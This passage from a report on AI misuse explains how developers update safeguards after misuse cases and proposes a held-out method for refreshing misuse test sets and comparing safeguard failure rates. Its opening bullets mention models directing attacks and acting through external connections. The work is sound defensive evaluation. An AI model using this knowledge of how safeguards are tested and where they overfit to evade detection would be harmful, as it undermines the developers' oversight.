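- a model deciding for itself where to go next in an attack
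- a model operating outside tools through connections such as the Model Context Protocol

Developers also make changes in response to individual cases. Anthropic built automated detections from the behaviour it saw in the Central African influence operation and added monitoring after it banned GTG-10007's accounts. Google used its November 2025 findings to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini.

Neither company's account gives detection rates from before and after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped. A developer could measure the improvement by revising its test set each time a new misuse report appears:

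1. Code the new cases with the same fields as the old ones.
2. Hold back some whole operations before anyone uses the report to train safeguards.
3. Add the other operations to the observed part and write variations on them.
4. Recalculate the weights for each tactic.
5. Run the current model and safeguards on both the old and new versions of the set.

The held-back operations show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases that inspired it. If updated safeguards catch 95% of attacks based on the observed operations but only 70% of comparable attacks based on the held-back ones, they are probably too specific to the observed operations. Once developers have used a held-back operation to fix a safeguard, the tester should move that operation to the observed part and hold back a newer one.

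If a tactic is missing from the latest report, the designer can give it less weight in the test set but should keep enough prompts that use it to notice if the safeguard against it stops working.

Running the same system on the old and new versions of a test set separates the effect of changing the test from the effect of changing the model. Suppose the current model fails on 2% of the observed cases in the old version and 5% of those in the new one. The new cases are harder for it, so a later model that fails on 4% of them may be an improvement, even though 4% is higher than the original 2%.
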